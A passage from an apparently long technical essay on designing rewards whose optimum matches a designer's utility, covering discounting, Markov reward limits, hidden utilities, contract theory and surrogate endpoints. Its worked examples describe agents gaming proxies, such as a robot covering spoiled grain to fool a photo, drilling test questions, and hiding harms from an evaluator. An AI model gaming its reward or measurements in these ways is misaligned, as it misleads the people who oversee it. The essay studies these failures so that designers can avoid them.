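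With discount factor $\gamma$, a stream of income that pays 1 for ten steps and then nothing has a discounted value of $(1-\gamma^{10})/(1-\gamma)$. A stream that pays nothing for ten steps and then 1 forever has a discounted value of $\gamma^{10}/(1-\gamma)$. The later stream is worth more only if $\gamma^{10}>\tfrac12$, which means $\gamma$ must be above about 0.933.

| Discount factor | Early stream | Late stream |
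|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 6.5 | 3.5 |
| 0.95 | 8.0 | 12.0 |
| 0.99 | 9.6 | 90.4 |

The average criterion gives the early stream 0 and the late stream 1. If the utility is 1 when income is still flowing on the closing date, the terminal-state criterion favours the late stream for any closing date after the first ten steps and the early stream for any earlier date.

If the early stream lasts $n$ steps and the late stream starts when it ends, the threshold discount factor is $2^{-1/n}$. For a controller that acts once a day and would have to give up ten years of reward to gain reward in all later years, the threshold is about 0.9998. A discount factor of 0.99, though close to 1, puts half of the total weight on the first 69 steps.

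*Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) argues that average reward suits tasks with no natural end, such as controlling an industrial process. Its flaw is the opposite of discounting's, since nothing that happens in a finite period affects the average. A policy that wastes the first million steps scores the same as one that doesn't, so the alignment condition fails if the designer cares about the waste.

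*Blackwell optimality* avoids both faults. A policy is Blackwell optimal if it is optimal for every discount factor close enough to 1. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2023) shows that when the discount factor is above a threshold that depends on the MDP, every policy that is optimal for the discounted reward is also Blackwell optimal and optimal for the average reward. So in a known finite environment, a designer who cares about the long-run average can use an ordinary discounted reward with a high enough discount factor.

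However, the threshold can be extremely close to 1. *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues, 2026) cites examples with random transitions and $n$ states in which $1/(1-\gamma)$ must be on the order of $2^{n/3}$, or roughly a million for 60 states. Standard algorithms also need more computation as $1/(1-\gamma)$ grows. The paper improves the general bounds on the threshold, but a designer needs to know the size of the rewards and a common denominator of the transition probabilities to use them.

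Often the designer doesn't know the transition probabilities. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) therefore requires the alignment condition to hold whatever they are. Suppose the utility is 1 if the agent ever reaches a target, and the reward is 1 on arrival, with a discount factor of 0.99. A slow route always arrives in eleven steps. A fast route arrives in one step with probability 0.95 and otherwise never. Ten extra steps of discounting multiply the slow route's reward by 0.904, which is less than 0.95, so the agent takes the fast route even though the slow one has higher expected utility. Raising the discount factor doesn't fix this, because the agent would still choose a fast route with a slightly higher chance of success. Alur and colleagues prove that no reduction to discounted reward is robust for goals of the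 form "eventually reach this" or "always avoid that", where robust means that nearly optimal policies for the reward are nearly optimal for the goal.

### Tasks that no Markov reward expresses

Armstrong's rewards can depend on the entire history. Most learning algorithms expect a *Markov reward*, which depends only on the latest step: the state, the action and perhaps the next state. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, asked which tasks such a reward can convey. They considered three types of task:

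- a set of acceptable policies, which should all be optimal while every other policy falls short;
- a ranking of policies, which may leave some pairs unranked;
- a ranking of trajectories of a fixed length, such as "reach the goal safely in under thirty steps, or else the subgoal in under twenty".

For each type, they proved that there are tasks no Markov reward can express. In a grid world where the state is the agent's position, one such task is "always move in the same direction". Four policies are acceptable: always north, always south, always east and always west. If a reward makes all four optimal, every direction is optimal in every square, so moving at random is optimal too. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) shows that a set of policies is the optimal set for some Markov reward exactly when it can be described by listing the permitted actions in each state and allowing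 every combination of them.

Abel and colleagues also give a polynomial-time test for whether a reward can express a task, where the task is a set of acceptable policies. The test computes how often each acceptable policy visits each state, and does the same for the "fringe", the policies that differ from an acceptable one in a single action. It then solves a linear program for the rewards, maximizing $\varepsilon$ subject to all acceptable policies having the same return and every fringe policy having a return at least $\varepsilon$ lower. If the maximum $\varepsilon$ is positive, the solution is a reward that expresses the task. Otherwise, no such reward exists. The test assumes that rewards can take any real value. If the designer must choose from a finite set of reward values, a version of the problem is NP-hard.

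Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting in experiments with small environments, mostly of four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets could not be expressed as step-by-step reward, and sets of very dissimilar policies were expressible less often. Random sets may be stranger than the ones designers want.

These results are less of a problem for the alignment condition than they appear. A designer who will accept an agent that always moves in the same direction, whichever it is, can reward moves north. The agent then always moves north, and it doesn't matter that the reward rules out the other three directions. More generally, if a policy that picks one fixed action in each state is optimal for $u$, rewarding only those actions satisfies the condition.

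The condition fails when every good policy needs memory or randomness. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) gives an example that needs memory, in which a car should visit a petrol station exactly once. At a junction, the car can either wait or drive to the station and back. Under any Markov reward, a car that visits once and then waits forever has the same average reward as one that always waits, because a single trip doesn't affect the average. So if visiting exactly once is optimal, never visiting is optimal too. Discounting doesn't help, because every discounted Markov reward in a finite MDP has an optimal policy without memory, and a car without memory either never visits the station or keeps going back. Randomness causes a similar problem in rock-paper-scissors. If playing each move with equal probability is optimal for a Markov reward, always playing rock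 is optimal too.

### Adding memory to the state

The car's designer can fix the problem by adding to the state a counter that records no visits, one visit, or more than one. The designer then gives a reward of 1 for each step on which the counter is at one. The long-run average reward is 1 for a car that visits once and 0 for a car that never visits or visits repeatedly. In the grid world, the designer can store the agent's first direction and reward each later move in that direction. This makes all four acceptable policies optimal and wandering suboptimal.

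A counter like this and the rewards attached to it form a *reward machine*. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* proves that finite reward machines with average reward suffice for a large class of goals built from "always", "eventually", "infinitely often" and "in this order". The designer doesn't need to know the transition probabilities. But no algorithm can guarantee a nearly optimal policy for such goals after any fixed amount of experience, so the agent may only approach the optimum in the limit. Alur and colleagues show that, in a fixed environment, discounted rewards cannot capture all goals of this kind, even with a reward machine's memory.

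The main drawback is that the number of states grows quickly. A three-valued counter triples it, and twenty yes-or-no facts about the past multiply it by about a million. If the state has to hold the whole history and each step can go ten ways, there are $10^{20}$ histories of length 20. An agent will almost never see the same one twice, so it can't learn much about any of them from repetition. Merging histories after which the designer has the same preferences about the future helps, but Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, points out that the merged set may still be uncountable.

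### Discounting that depends on the state

Pitis also questions the fixed discount factor. In his example, an agent walks forever along a cliff with three parallel paths and can jump down one level at a time but cannot climb back. Staying on the low path has utility 100, the high path 50, and the middle path 0, and various routes down have their own utilities. None of these preferences looks irrational. But when Pitis fits a three-state MDP with a discount factor of 0.9 to the optimal behaviour, staying on the high path has value −30 and staying on the middle path −20, which reverses their order. The reversal occurs at every fixed discount factor.

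Pitis starts instead from seven axioms. Four of them are a version of von Neumann and Morgenstern's. The others require the designer to ignore actions that can never occur, to keep to the same ranking of plans before and after the agent acts, and to give the infinitely distant future no weight of its own. From these axioms Pitis derives

$$U(s,a,\Pi)=R(s,a)+\Gamma(s,a)\,\mathbb{E}\big[U(s',\Pi)\big],$$

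where $\Pi$ is the policy that the agent follows after action $a$. The factor $\Gamma$ can vary from step to step, for example because one step takes a day and another a year. It can even exceed 1 at some steps, as long as discounting wins in the long run.

Pitis proves that for any fixed discount factor $\gamma<1$, the reward $R(s,a)=U^*(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[U^*(s')]$, where $U^*$ is the utility of acting optimally from then on, has the same optimal policy as the utility. However, the designer has to know the optimal policy's utility from every state to write this reward down, and the reward can still rank suboptimal policies incorrectly.

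### The reward hypothesis

The computer scientist Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis* is that we can think of every goal as maximising the expected sum of a scalar reward. Bowling and colleagues worked out exactly what preferences have to be like for this to be true. If rewards may depend on the whole history, von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions are enough, since the designer can pay for each change in utility, as Armstrong does. A Markov reward needs a fifth condition, *temporal γ-indifference*. If $t$ is one step of experience and $A$ and $B$ are two possible continuations, then

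$$u(t\cdot A)-u(t\cdot B)=\gamma(t)\,\big(u(A)-u(B)\big),$$

where $t\cdot A$ means $t$ followed by $A$ and $\gamma(t)$ lies between 0 and 1. In other words, a step can shrink the difference between two futures but cannot affect their comparison in any other way. Bowling and colleagues state the condition without utilities, as indifference between gambles. When $\gamma(t)=1$, for example, an even chance of "$t$ then $A$" or "$B$" must be exactly as good as an even chance of "$t$ then $B$" or "$A$".

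To derive a reward, let $B$ be the empty history, which has utility 0. The equation becomes $u(t\cdot A)=u(t)+\gamma(t)u(A)$, and the reward for the step is $r(t)=u(t)$. Bowling and colleagues prove that the five conditions are necessary and sufficient, and have checked the theorem in the proof assistant Lean. The theorem covers discounted, average and episodic rewards because the preferences determine $\gamma(t)$.

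### Are the axioms reasonable?

If preferences are incomplete, there may be no single $u$ for the reward to match. Even complete preferences over finite histories can leave policies unranked. Bowling and colleagues count one policy as at least as good as another if its histories are at least as good from some point on. If two policies keep overtaking each other forever, neither meets this test. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, call this definition one natural choice among others and consider it an open question which axioms are right.

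Continuity requires that if $A$ is better than $B$ and $B$ is better than $C$, some gamble between $A$ and $C$ is exactly as good as $B$. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) describes a designer for whom any chance of catastrophe is worse than none, regardless of the other possible outcomes. If $C$ is the catastrophe, every gamble that might lead to $C$ is worse than $B$, while getting $A$ for certain is better than $B$, so no gamble is exactly as good as $B$. Representing such preferences requires a reward with two components, where the agent compares safety first and uses the other component only to break ties.

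In a single finite environment, a single numerical reward can give the right optimum if the penalty for catastrophe is large enough. If a risky plan earns 5 more reward and adds 0.001 to the chance of catastrophe, any penalty above 5,000 is enough. If the plan adds only one in a million, the penalty must exceed 5 million. Because the added risk can be arbitrarily small, no penalty is large enough for every environment. But few people put safety strictly first, since that would mean refusing even the slightest extra risk of death for any amount of convenience, and most people accept such risks every day.

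Independence means that mixing two options with the same third option never reverses a preference between them. Constraints can violate it, as Bowling and colleagues show. Suppose a designer wants as much profit as possible while expected pollution stays at or below 10 units:

| Plan | Expected pollution | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 5 |
| B | 15 | 9 |
| Half A, half closing down | 5 | 2.5 |
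| Half B, half closing down | 7.5 | 4.5 |

The designer prefers A to B because B breaks the limit. But if a coin toss may close the factory under either plan, both plans are within the limit and the designer prefers B. If the limit was only a rough way to express that pollution is bad, a penalty per unit of pollution would express it better and satisfy independence. If it is a legal limit on expected emissions, the reversal reflects what the designer wants.

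Temporal γ-indifference seems the most doubtful of the five conditions for long-run utilities, because people care how an outcome came about. A reader of Armstrong's post gave the example of a better world that one can reach only by killing everyone and replacing them with happier people. Whether the factory should deliver bottles next week may also depend on what it promised last month. The designer can restore the condition by adding outstanding promises to the state, but has to know which facts about the past matter, and storing them takes extra memory.

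People's actual choices are also known to violate axioms like these. Bowling and colleagues cite experiments by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, and reply that a person's goals are distinct from their behaviour in pursuing them. This is reasonable, since a designer may not want an agent to copy the designer's mistakes. But the axioms don't determine which of the designer's inconsistent choices were mistakes, so someone has to decide.

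## What it means for a utility to be unobserved

So far, we have assumed that the designer can work out the utility of any course of events, at least once it is over. But often a designer knows what a good outcome would be and never finds out whether it happened.

Take a robot that looks after a grain store over the winter. The owner wants the grain to be sound in spring, so sound grain has utility 1 and spoiled grain 0. The grain then goes to a distant buyer, and all the owner ever sees is a photo of the surface. The robot has three policies:

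| Policy | Chance that the grain is sound | Chance that the photo looks good |
|---|---|---|
| Dry the grain | 0.9 | 0.93 |
| Cover the surface with fresh grain | 0.2 | 1 |
| Neglect it | 0 | 0.3 |

A reward based on the photo consists of two numbers, $g$ for a photo that looks good and $b$ for one that looks bad. A policy with probability $p$ of a good photo earns $b+(g-b)p$ on average. Covering the surface earns the most if $g$ is larger than $b$, neglect earns the most if $b$ is larger, and all three policies tie if the two are equal. Drying is by far the best policy for the owner, but no reward based on the photo makes it strictly best for the robot.

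A robot that covers the surface with probability 0.9 and otherwise neglects the grain gets a good photo with probability 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.93, exactly as often as a robot that dries the grain. Whatever $g$ and $b$ are, drying therefore earns a weighted average of what the other two policies earn, so it cannot earn more than the better of them. The mixture is much worse for the owner than drying, because it leaves the grain sound with a probability of only 0.18.

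Taking more photos doesn't help. Suppose the store has a hundred independent bins and the owner gets a photo of each. If the robot independently covers each bin with probability 0.9 and otherwise neglects it, the hundred photos have the same joint distribution as if it had dried every bin. More photos would help only if the robot had to treat all bins alike. Under that restriction, an owner with two bins could give a reward of 1 if exactly one photo looks good, −1 if neither does and 0 if both do. Drying both bins earns 0.125 on average, covering both earns 0 and neglecting both earns −0.07. But a robot that can treat the bins differently earns 0.7 on average by covering one and neglecting the other.

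### The mixture test

The same reasoning gives a general test. Let $P_\pi(o)$ be the probability that policy $\pi$ leaves the record $o$ in the designer's hands. The expected reward is

$$J_r(\pi)=\sum_o r(o)\,P_\pi(o),$$

which is linear in these probabilities, as it was in the occupancy measure. If the agent chooses among finitely many policies, some reward makes $\pi$ strictly best exactly when $P_\pi$ is not a mixture of the distributions that the other policies produce. One direction is the averaging argument above. For the other, note that the mixtures of the other distributions form a polytope. If $P_\pi$ lies outside it, a flat surface separates the two, and the coefficients of that surface are a suitable reward, with one number for each possible record.

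The alignment condition allows ties among policies that are equally good for $u$, so it can hold as long as at least one of the best policies has a distribution that is not a mixture of the distributions of worse policies.

When a photo is either good or bad, each policy's distribution over photos is a single number, the chance of a good photo, so a reward can single out only the policies with the highest and lowest chance. A more detailed record can let a reward single out other policies. Suppose a sharper camera can distinguish a spotless surface from a good but dusty one, and drying raises dust. The probability of a good but dusty photo is 0.6 if the robot dries the grain, 0.1 if it covers the surface and 0.2 if it neglects it. A reward of 1 for a good but dusty photo and 0 otherwise then makes drying strictly best.

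The owner doesn't want dust, so this reward no longer measures how good the photo is. *What You See Isn't Always What You Want*, an essay on rewards that grade single observations, makes the general point that many world states can produce the same image, so even an ideal judge cannot tell whether a black image is good or bad. The designer has to choose rewards for their effect on behaviour, and that effect depends on what else the agent can do. A reward for blue pixels might lead an agent to look at blue objects, unless it can show itself a plain blue image forever. Likewise, the reward for dusty photos fails if the robot learns to sprinkle dust on spoiled grain. The essay also notes that the problem goes away if the agent observes the whole state, at least in finite deterministic environments, and that grading whole sequences of observations makes it possible to reward more behaviours.

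Economists know the mixture test from contract theory, in which an employer pays for results without seeing what the worker did. Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists*, credit it to Hermalin and Katz (1991). In this version, each action has a cost to the worker, and payments can induce an action unless some mixture of other actions gives the same distribution of results at a lower average cost. Suppose payments make the action at least as good for the worker as every alternative. If we average these comparisons using the mixture's weights, the payments cancel, so the action cannot cost more than the mixture. The converse follows from linear programming duality.

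Costs can therefore help or hurt the designer. If drying costs the robot 1, covering costs 3 and neglect costs nothing, the mixture costs 2.7. A payment of 10 for a good photo then gives the robot a net 8.3 for drying, 7 for covering and 3 for neglect. If drying instead costs 3 and covering costs 1, the mixture costs 0.9, and no payment based on the photo will get the grain dried. But a robot that maximizes only its reward bears these costs only if the designer deducts them from that reward, which requires measuring something about what the robot did.

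A designer can also leave the agent uncertain about which payment rule applies. *Ambiguous Contracts* (2023) studies a principal who announces several payment rules and an agent who judges each action by the rule that pays it least. Mixtures of actions then no longer put an action out of reach; only a single cheaper action that produces exactly the same distribution does. In the grain store, one rule could pay 1 for a good photo and the other about 13.3 for a bad one. Drying has an expected payment of 0.93 under both rules, while covering gets nothing under the second and neglect gets 0.3 under the first, so a cautious robot would dry the grain. This result depends on an unusual agent. One that maximises expected reward would average the two rules into a single one, and a cautious robot that is willing to randomise could mix covering and neglect to get 0.93 under both.

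### Hidden rewards that an experiment can reveal

In *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, Kosoy (2019) distinguishes rewards that the agent does not perceive from rewards that no experiment can reveal. Someone in Dominica who gives money to a malaria charity to save a life in Africa will probably never perceive the result, but researchers could measure whether people there survive. If the donor instead cared about an invisible being whose existence made no difference to anything, no measurement could ever help the donor decide what to do.

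Kosoy gives a minimal example of a problem that an agent cannot learn to solve. Two buttons control a lamp in a sealed box. One turns the lamp on for the next step, the other turns it off, and the agent doesn't know which is which. Each step has utility 1 if the lamp is on and 0 if it is off, except that the starting state has utility ½. The agent knows these utilities and can undo any mistake at the next step, but it gets the same observation whatever it does, so it never learns which button turns the lamp on. If the two possibilities are equally likely, every policy has an expected utility of ½ per step, or 5 in total with a discount factor of 0.9. An agent that knew which button to press would get ½ + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9.5.

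A natural substitute for a reward that nobody perceives is its expected value given the history $h$ of actions and observations:

$$\hat r(h)=\mathbb{E}\big[u(s)\mid h\big],$$

where $u(s)$ is the utility of the hidden current state, and the expectation uses the designer's prior probabilities for the possible environments. Averaging $\hat r$ over the histories that a policy can produce gives back the policy's expected utility. The substitute therefore ranks all policies as the utility does, and it satisfies the alignment condition for a designer who judges policies by their expected utility under that prior. It also rewards useful experiments without any added bonus. Suppose that the agent can spend the first step, at a utility of 0, finding out which button works. It then expects 1 at every later step, for a total of 9 instead of 5.

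For this to work, the history that sets the reward has to include what the agent did. In the grain store, given a good photo, the grain is sound with probability at least 0.89 if the robot dried it, 0.2 if the robot covered the surface, and 0 if it did neither. An owner who also had a reliable log of the robot's work could set the reward to the expected soundness given the log and the photo. This reward averages 0.9 for drying, 0.2 for covering and 0 for neglect. An evaluator who sees less of the history than the agent does cannot calculate the same expectation.

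The substitute does not preserve *Bayesian regret*, which is how much less the agent gets on average than an agent that knew the true environment from the start. With the two buttons, the substitute reward is ½ at every step whatever the agent does, so knowing the true environment would not increase it. Regret is therefore zero when measured in the substitute, although it is 4.5 when measured in utility. A designer who checked only the substitute would conclude that the agent had nothing left to learn. Kosoy adds that the substitute can be a complicated function of the whole history, so a general-purpose learning algorithm may need much more computation to maximise it.

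### Which hidden rewards are measurable

To rule out cases like the sealed lamp, Kosoy defines a state by its observable consequences. An *instrumental state* specifies the probabilities of all future observations for every way the agent might act. Two states with the same probabilities count as one, so they must have the same reward. An *instrumental reward function* assigns a number to each instrumental state. It is continuous, and its value for a mixture of states is the average of its values for those states, because no observation could distinguish the mixture from a lottery over them.

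The averaging condition excludes some preferences that sound reasonable. Suppose an agent can press one of two buttons, once, and then sees a green or a red light. We can plot each instrumental state as a point in a square, with the chance of green after the left button on one axis and after the right button on the other. The centre of the square is an even mixture of "both green" and "both red", but also of "only left green" and "only right green". If a designer gives a reward of 1 when the two buttons would produce the same colour and 0 otherwise, the centre must have a reward of 1 according to the first mixture and 0 according to the second. No experiment can estimate this reward, because the agent can press only one of the buttons.

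For Kosoy, an experiment is a policy that is certain to stop eventually, together with a bounded score for what the agent has seen by then. Its average score, as a function of the state in which it begins, is an instrumental reward function. Kosoy also proves the converse, that every instrumental reward function with values between 0 and 1 is the average score of some experiment with scores between −2 and 2.

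The estimate from each experiment is right on average, but a single run may be far off, and the experiment may destroy what it measures. Kosoy imagines a machine whose goal is to make paperclips inside a closed box. It shapes scrap metal by pulling levers outside and can open a shutter to see the result, but opening the shutter makes the tools inside move chaotically and ruins whatever is there. The machine should open the shutter now and then to learn how the levers work, and otherwise leave it closed, even though it then can't see the paperclips.

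Agents can learn to do well with rewards like these. Kosoy analyses an agent that sees every state but doesn't know what the states mean, such as a robot that has to sort gold and silver balls by weight. It can tell the metals apart by colour but needs an experiment to find out which is heavier. Some learning policy has an average regret per step that goes to zero as the discount factor $\gamma$ approaches 1, and the bound on this regret shrinks roughly as the cube root of $1-\gamma$. For rewards that the agent perceives directly, the bound shrinks roughly as the square root. Ignoring logarithms, halving the bound therefore requires a horizon eight times as long when the agent doesn't know what the states mean, and four times as long when it perceives rewards directly. The bound also increases with the length of an experiment and the variety of rewards the agent considers possible.

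The theorem assumes there are no traps, meaning mistakes from which the agent can never recover. This is a strong assumption for long-run outcomes. It also rules out the agent's own destruction, which raises a further problem. A bodyguard robot, for example, might be able to save a person only by blocking bullets with its body. If the robot observes nothing after its destruction, all the futures in which it no longer exists are the same instrumental state, so they have the same reward whether the person lives or dies. The same would apply to a designer who cares about what happens after an agent is switched off. Kosoy suggests giving the agent an adviser who knows about traps and can approve a sacrifice, but leaves the proof for future work.

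### What the designer can measure

The designer may be able to measure what the agent did, the circumstances in which it acted, or both. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) classifies what rewards can achieve by how precise these measurements are. The paper's "state" is a fact about the world that the agent does not choose, such as how damp the grain was when it arrived. The designer may set rewards as high or low as necessary and forbid actions outright.

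| | No measure of the state | Coarse measure of the state | Exact measure of the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No measure of the action** | Rewards are futile | Rewards can draw out the agent's beliefs, as far as the signal distinguishes them | Rewards can draw out the agent's belief about the state, but not its preferences or abilities |
| **Coarse measure of the action** | Rewards separate actions only where the measurement does | Rewards respond to both rough signals | Rewards for roughly measured actions can vary with the state |
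| **Exact measure of the action** | Each action has one reward, the same in every state | Each action's reward can vary with a rough signal of the state | Every combination of action and state can have its own reward, and the designer gets the best possible result |

The photo gives a coarse measure of the action and no measure of the state. For the other cells, suppose grain arrives damp or dry and the robot can tell which. Damp grain needs the dryer, but dry grain cracks in it. An owner who knows only whether the dryer ran has to give the same reward for running it in both cases, so the robot will always run it, never run it, or be indifferent. An owner who knows only how damp the grain was can reward the robot for reporting the dampness accurately, but not for acting on it. An owner who knows both can give a reward of 1 for drying damp grain or leaving dry grain alone, and 0 otherwise.

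A coarse measure is sometimes good enough. Suppose the owner's moisture meter is right 80% of the time, and the robot gets a reward of 1 whenever its action matches the reading. The right action earns 0.8 on average and the wrong one 0.2, so the reward still has the right optimum. If the robot had a preference of its own, as the agents in the paper by Bergemann and colleagues do, the owner might have to offer a larger reward. But if the meter gave the same readings for damp and dry grain, no reward based on them would work. The measurement has to reflect the differences that determine which action is best.

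The table requires a designer who can say how good each action is in each state. An owner with a perfect recording of everything in the store would still need to know which parts correspond to "sound grain".

### Utilities over an agent's model

The proposal in *Model-based Utility Functions* to define utility on the agent's own model works in two steps. From its history $h$ of actions and observations, the agent picks the most probable model $q$, where simpler models have higher prior probability. It then averages the utility over the hidden sequences of states $z$ that the model allows:

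$$u(h)=\sum_z P(z\mid h,q)\,u_q(h,z).$$

This is again an expected utility given the history, but it uses a single learned model instead of a mixture of all possible models.

Hibbard's first example is a small world with three yes-or-no variables, of which the agent observes two. The utility is 1 when the agent's action matches "the variable that is not observed". The observations nearly always repeat a pattern of seven steps. Two yes-or-no variables have only four combinations, too few to keep track of seven steps, so the agent can infer that there is a third, and the phrase in its utility function refers to that variable in its model. The agent also has a "delusion box" that lets it set its own readings, but Hibbard proves that the agent will not use it. The agent needs accurate readings to match the hidden variable, because with false ones it would have to extrapolate the pattern, which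 breaks with probability 0.01 at each step.

The agent avoids deluding itself because it needs information, so this protection has limits. Hibbard points out that if the pattern never broke, an agent with an accurate model would lose nothing by deluding itself. The agent also has no reason to correct a description that picks out the wrong thing. Hibbard suggests that designers could use text, images and recordings to describe a person whose health should count toward the utility, such as "John Smith", and let the agent find the match in its model. The description may match several things, or it may match nothing, in which case the agent fails or keeps looking. In chess, the designer can write the model in advance, so no matching is needed. But a designer who knows nothing about the environment cannot define a utility over the model.

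### When the model changes

Even a successful match may not last, because a capable agent will replace its model with a better one. A model's *ontology* is the set of things and states it contains. If an agent gives up the ontology in which its utility is defined, it faces the problem of what to do with that utility, which de Blanc (2011) named an "ontological crisis" in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. Suppose an agent trained in classical physics has to keep a room at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If it switches to a quantum model, its basic vocabulary may no longer include atoms, leaving its goal undefined. A goal defined by sensor readings would survive the change, but the designer cares about the room, not the readings.

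de Blanc proposes to translate each state of the new model into a probability distribution over states of the old one. The agent also needs a translation in the other direction. It chooses the pair so that each model can stand in for the other as accurately as possible. If it translates a new state into the old model, predicts the result of an action there and translates the result back, the answer should be close to what the new model predicts directly. The two models should also agree about sensor readings. The utility of a new state is then the expected utility of its translation.

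In de Blanc's test, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four cells and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five cells. A simple search matched the ends of the new corridor to those of the old one, and the new middle cell about equally to the old second and third cells. The right-hand end still has utility 1 and every other cell 0, which is what most people would expect.

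The same translation would be harder to judge if the agent had wanted to stand in the third of the four cells. It would give the new middle cell a utility of 0.496 and the fourth cell a utility of 1, so the agent should now stand in the fourth. That is correct if the designer meant "next to the right-hand end", but wrong if the designer meant "two steps from the left-hand end". Both descriptions fit the same cell in the old corridor, so the designer never had to choose between them, and neither model contains the information needed to tell which one the designer meant.

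de Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says that it is not practical for large models. Kosoy's instrumental rewards avoid translation altogether, since they depend only on predictions, which every model makes. But designers usually think in terms of grain and people, and would have to extend a reward from their own ontology to every state that any model might describe. The values they give to familiar states determine the reward only for combinations of those states. Kosoy considers choosing the simplest extension, and leaves open whether de Blanc's translation produces an instrumental reward function at all.

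### Utilities over the designer's model

The designer's own model of the world may also be wrong. In *The Pointers Problem*, John Wentworth observes that people's values are mostly about *latent variables*, which they infer rather than sense directly, such as trees, cars and other people's happiness. People care about the true values of these variables, not just their own estimates, but the variables are defined only within a person's model of the world. For example, someone may want ghosts to be happy, not just to seem happy. If there are no ghosts, it is unclear what an agent should do to satisfy this wish.

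An agent that maximises a person's own estimate of how good things are can go wrong when the person doesn't see everything that matters. Wentworth imagines a system that shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks for a ranking. Some of the worlds contain a genocide in an obscure country, which the person notices and ranks low only if the pictures include a news report of mass graves. The system may then learn to rank worlds higher when the killings stay out of the news. Asking the person to rank actions instead doesn't solve the problem, because the person would have to predict what each action leads to. Some actions may not even fit into the person's model of the world, as genetic engineering would not have fitted into a premodern thinker's.

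If the system uses the person's model, its predictions may be wrong, but a better model may not contain the things that the utility depends on. Some concepts should carry over, however. Wentworth argues that "tree" refers to a pattern that occurs all over the Earth, and that even an alien could recognise it, because examining one tree gives information about others. One reader of *What You See Isn't Always What You Want* was similarly optimistic because trained networks already seem to represent some human concepts. The reader conceded that an agent that optimises hard for a learned concept of "diamond" may make strange objects at the edge of the concept, which the network classifies as diamonds but people do not.

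The examples in *The Pointers Problem* vary in difficulty. Someone who cares about the happiness of people they will never meet cannot observe it, but other people could measure it, so in Kosoy's terms it is merely imperceptible. Someone may also hope that a friend who went missing ten years ago went on to have a happy life. If the friend has since died and left no trace, no experiment can reveal whether that happened. A designer could still reward an agent for the expected happiness of people like this friend, because the designer's model includes them and assigns some probability to their being happy. An agent whose model contains no ghosts cannot calculate even an expected value for the happiness of ghosts.

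## Rewarding early signs of a late outcome

Some utilities are unobserved only because the outcome comes late. A school district can find out whether its pupils graduate, but an agent that learns by trial and error would have to wait years for feedback on each attempt. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) quotes a 2019 review in which technology companies report that most of their online experiments run for two weeks or less, although they care about long-term effects. Late outcomes can also be rare or expensive to measure. *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (Prentice, 1989) points out that using a more frequent or earlier outcome can make a medical trial smaller and shorter, and sometimes determines whether the trial is feasible.

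Designers therefore look for a *surrogate*, an early measurement that stands in for the late outcome, as tumour size does for survival in cancer trials. Rewarding the surrogate gives the right optimum if one demanding condition holds.

### When an early measurement is enough

Other researchers had called a measurement a surrogate if it was well correlated with the outcome. Prentice asked for more. Among patients with the same surrogate history, the rate of the true outcome must be the same under every treatment in the comparison. For an agent, the treatments are the policies it can choose. If $S$ is the surrogate, a version of the criterion for expected utility is

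$$\mathbb{E}[u\mid S=s,\pi]=\mathbb{E}[u\mid S=s]\quad\text{for every policy }\pi.$$

In words, once we know the surrogate, knowing which policy produced it doesn't change our estimate of the outcome. Write $m(s)$ for the expected utility given $S=s$, and pay the agent $m(S)$ once, when the measurement arrives. Then

$$J_r(\pi)=\sum_s P_\pi(s)\,m(s)=\sum_s P_\pi(s)\,\mathbb{E}[u\mid S=s,\pi]=J_u(\pi).$$

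The reward ranks every policy as the utility does, so the alignment condition holds, and nobody has to wait for the outcome.

Suppose a tutoring program teaches maths until a test in June, and the designer wants pupils to graduate four years later. In past records, 90% of pupils who passed the test graduated, and 50% of those who failed. The designer pays 0.9 for a pass and 0.5 for a fail:

| Policy | Chance of passing | Expected reward | Chance of graduating |
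|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary lessons | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Careful lessons | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Drilling last year's questions | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.60 |

A pass indicates the same knowledge of maths after either kind of lesson, and the reward is exactly right for both. With drilling, pupils can pass without knowing maths, and it has the highest reward but the lowest utility.

The photo in the grain store fails the criterion for the same reason. A good photo means sound grain if the robot dried the grain, but usually means spoiled grain if the robot covered it. In an MDP, the full world state when the agent stops acting always meets the criterion, because what happens next depends only on that state, but a test or a photo records only part of it. If the agent keeps acting after the measurement, even the full state may not be enough, because the outcome also depends on what the agent does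 next.

Whether a measurement is a surrogate thus depends on the alternatives being compared. Prentice suggests that blood pressure might serve as a surrogate for heart disease in a comparison of blood pressure drugs, but probably not in a comparison of drugs that lower cholesterol. In another of his examples, how much people smoke might serve as a surrogate for lung cancer in a comparison of educational programmes, but not in a comparison of drugs meant to prevent the disease.

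Defining a surrogate can be hard even for one kind of treatment. Prentice considers using "advanced" breast cancer as a surrogate for death from breast cancer in trials of screening. The definition has to be broad enough that the cancers it leaves out carry almost no risk of death, but narrow enough that screened and unscreened women are equally likely to die after an advanced diagnosis.

Prentice was "somewhat pessimistic" about finding surrogates that meet the criterion. He cited the Multiple Risk Factor Intervention Trial, whose programme improved participants' blood pressure, smoking habits and cholesterol but did not produce the expected difference in deaths from heart disease.

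### The surrogate paradox

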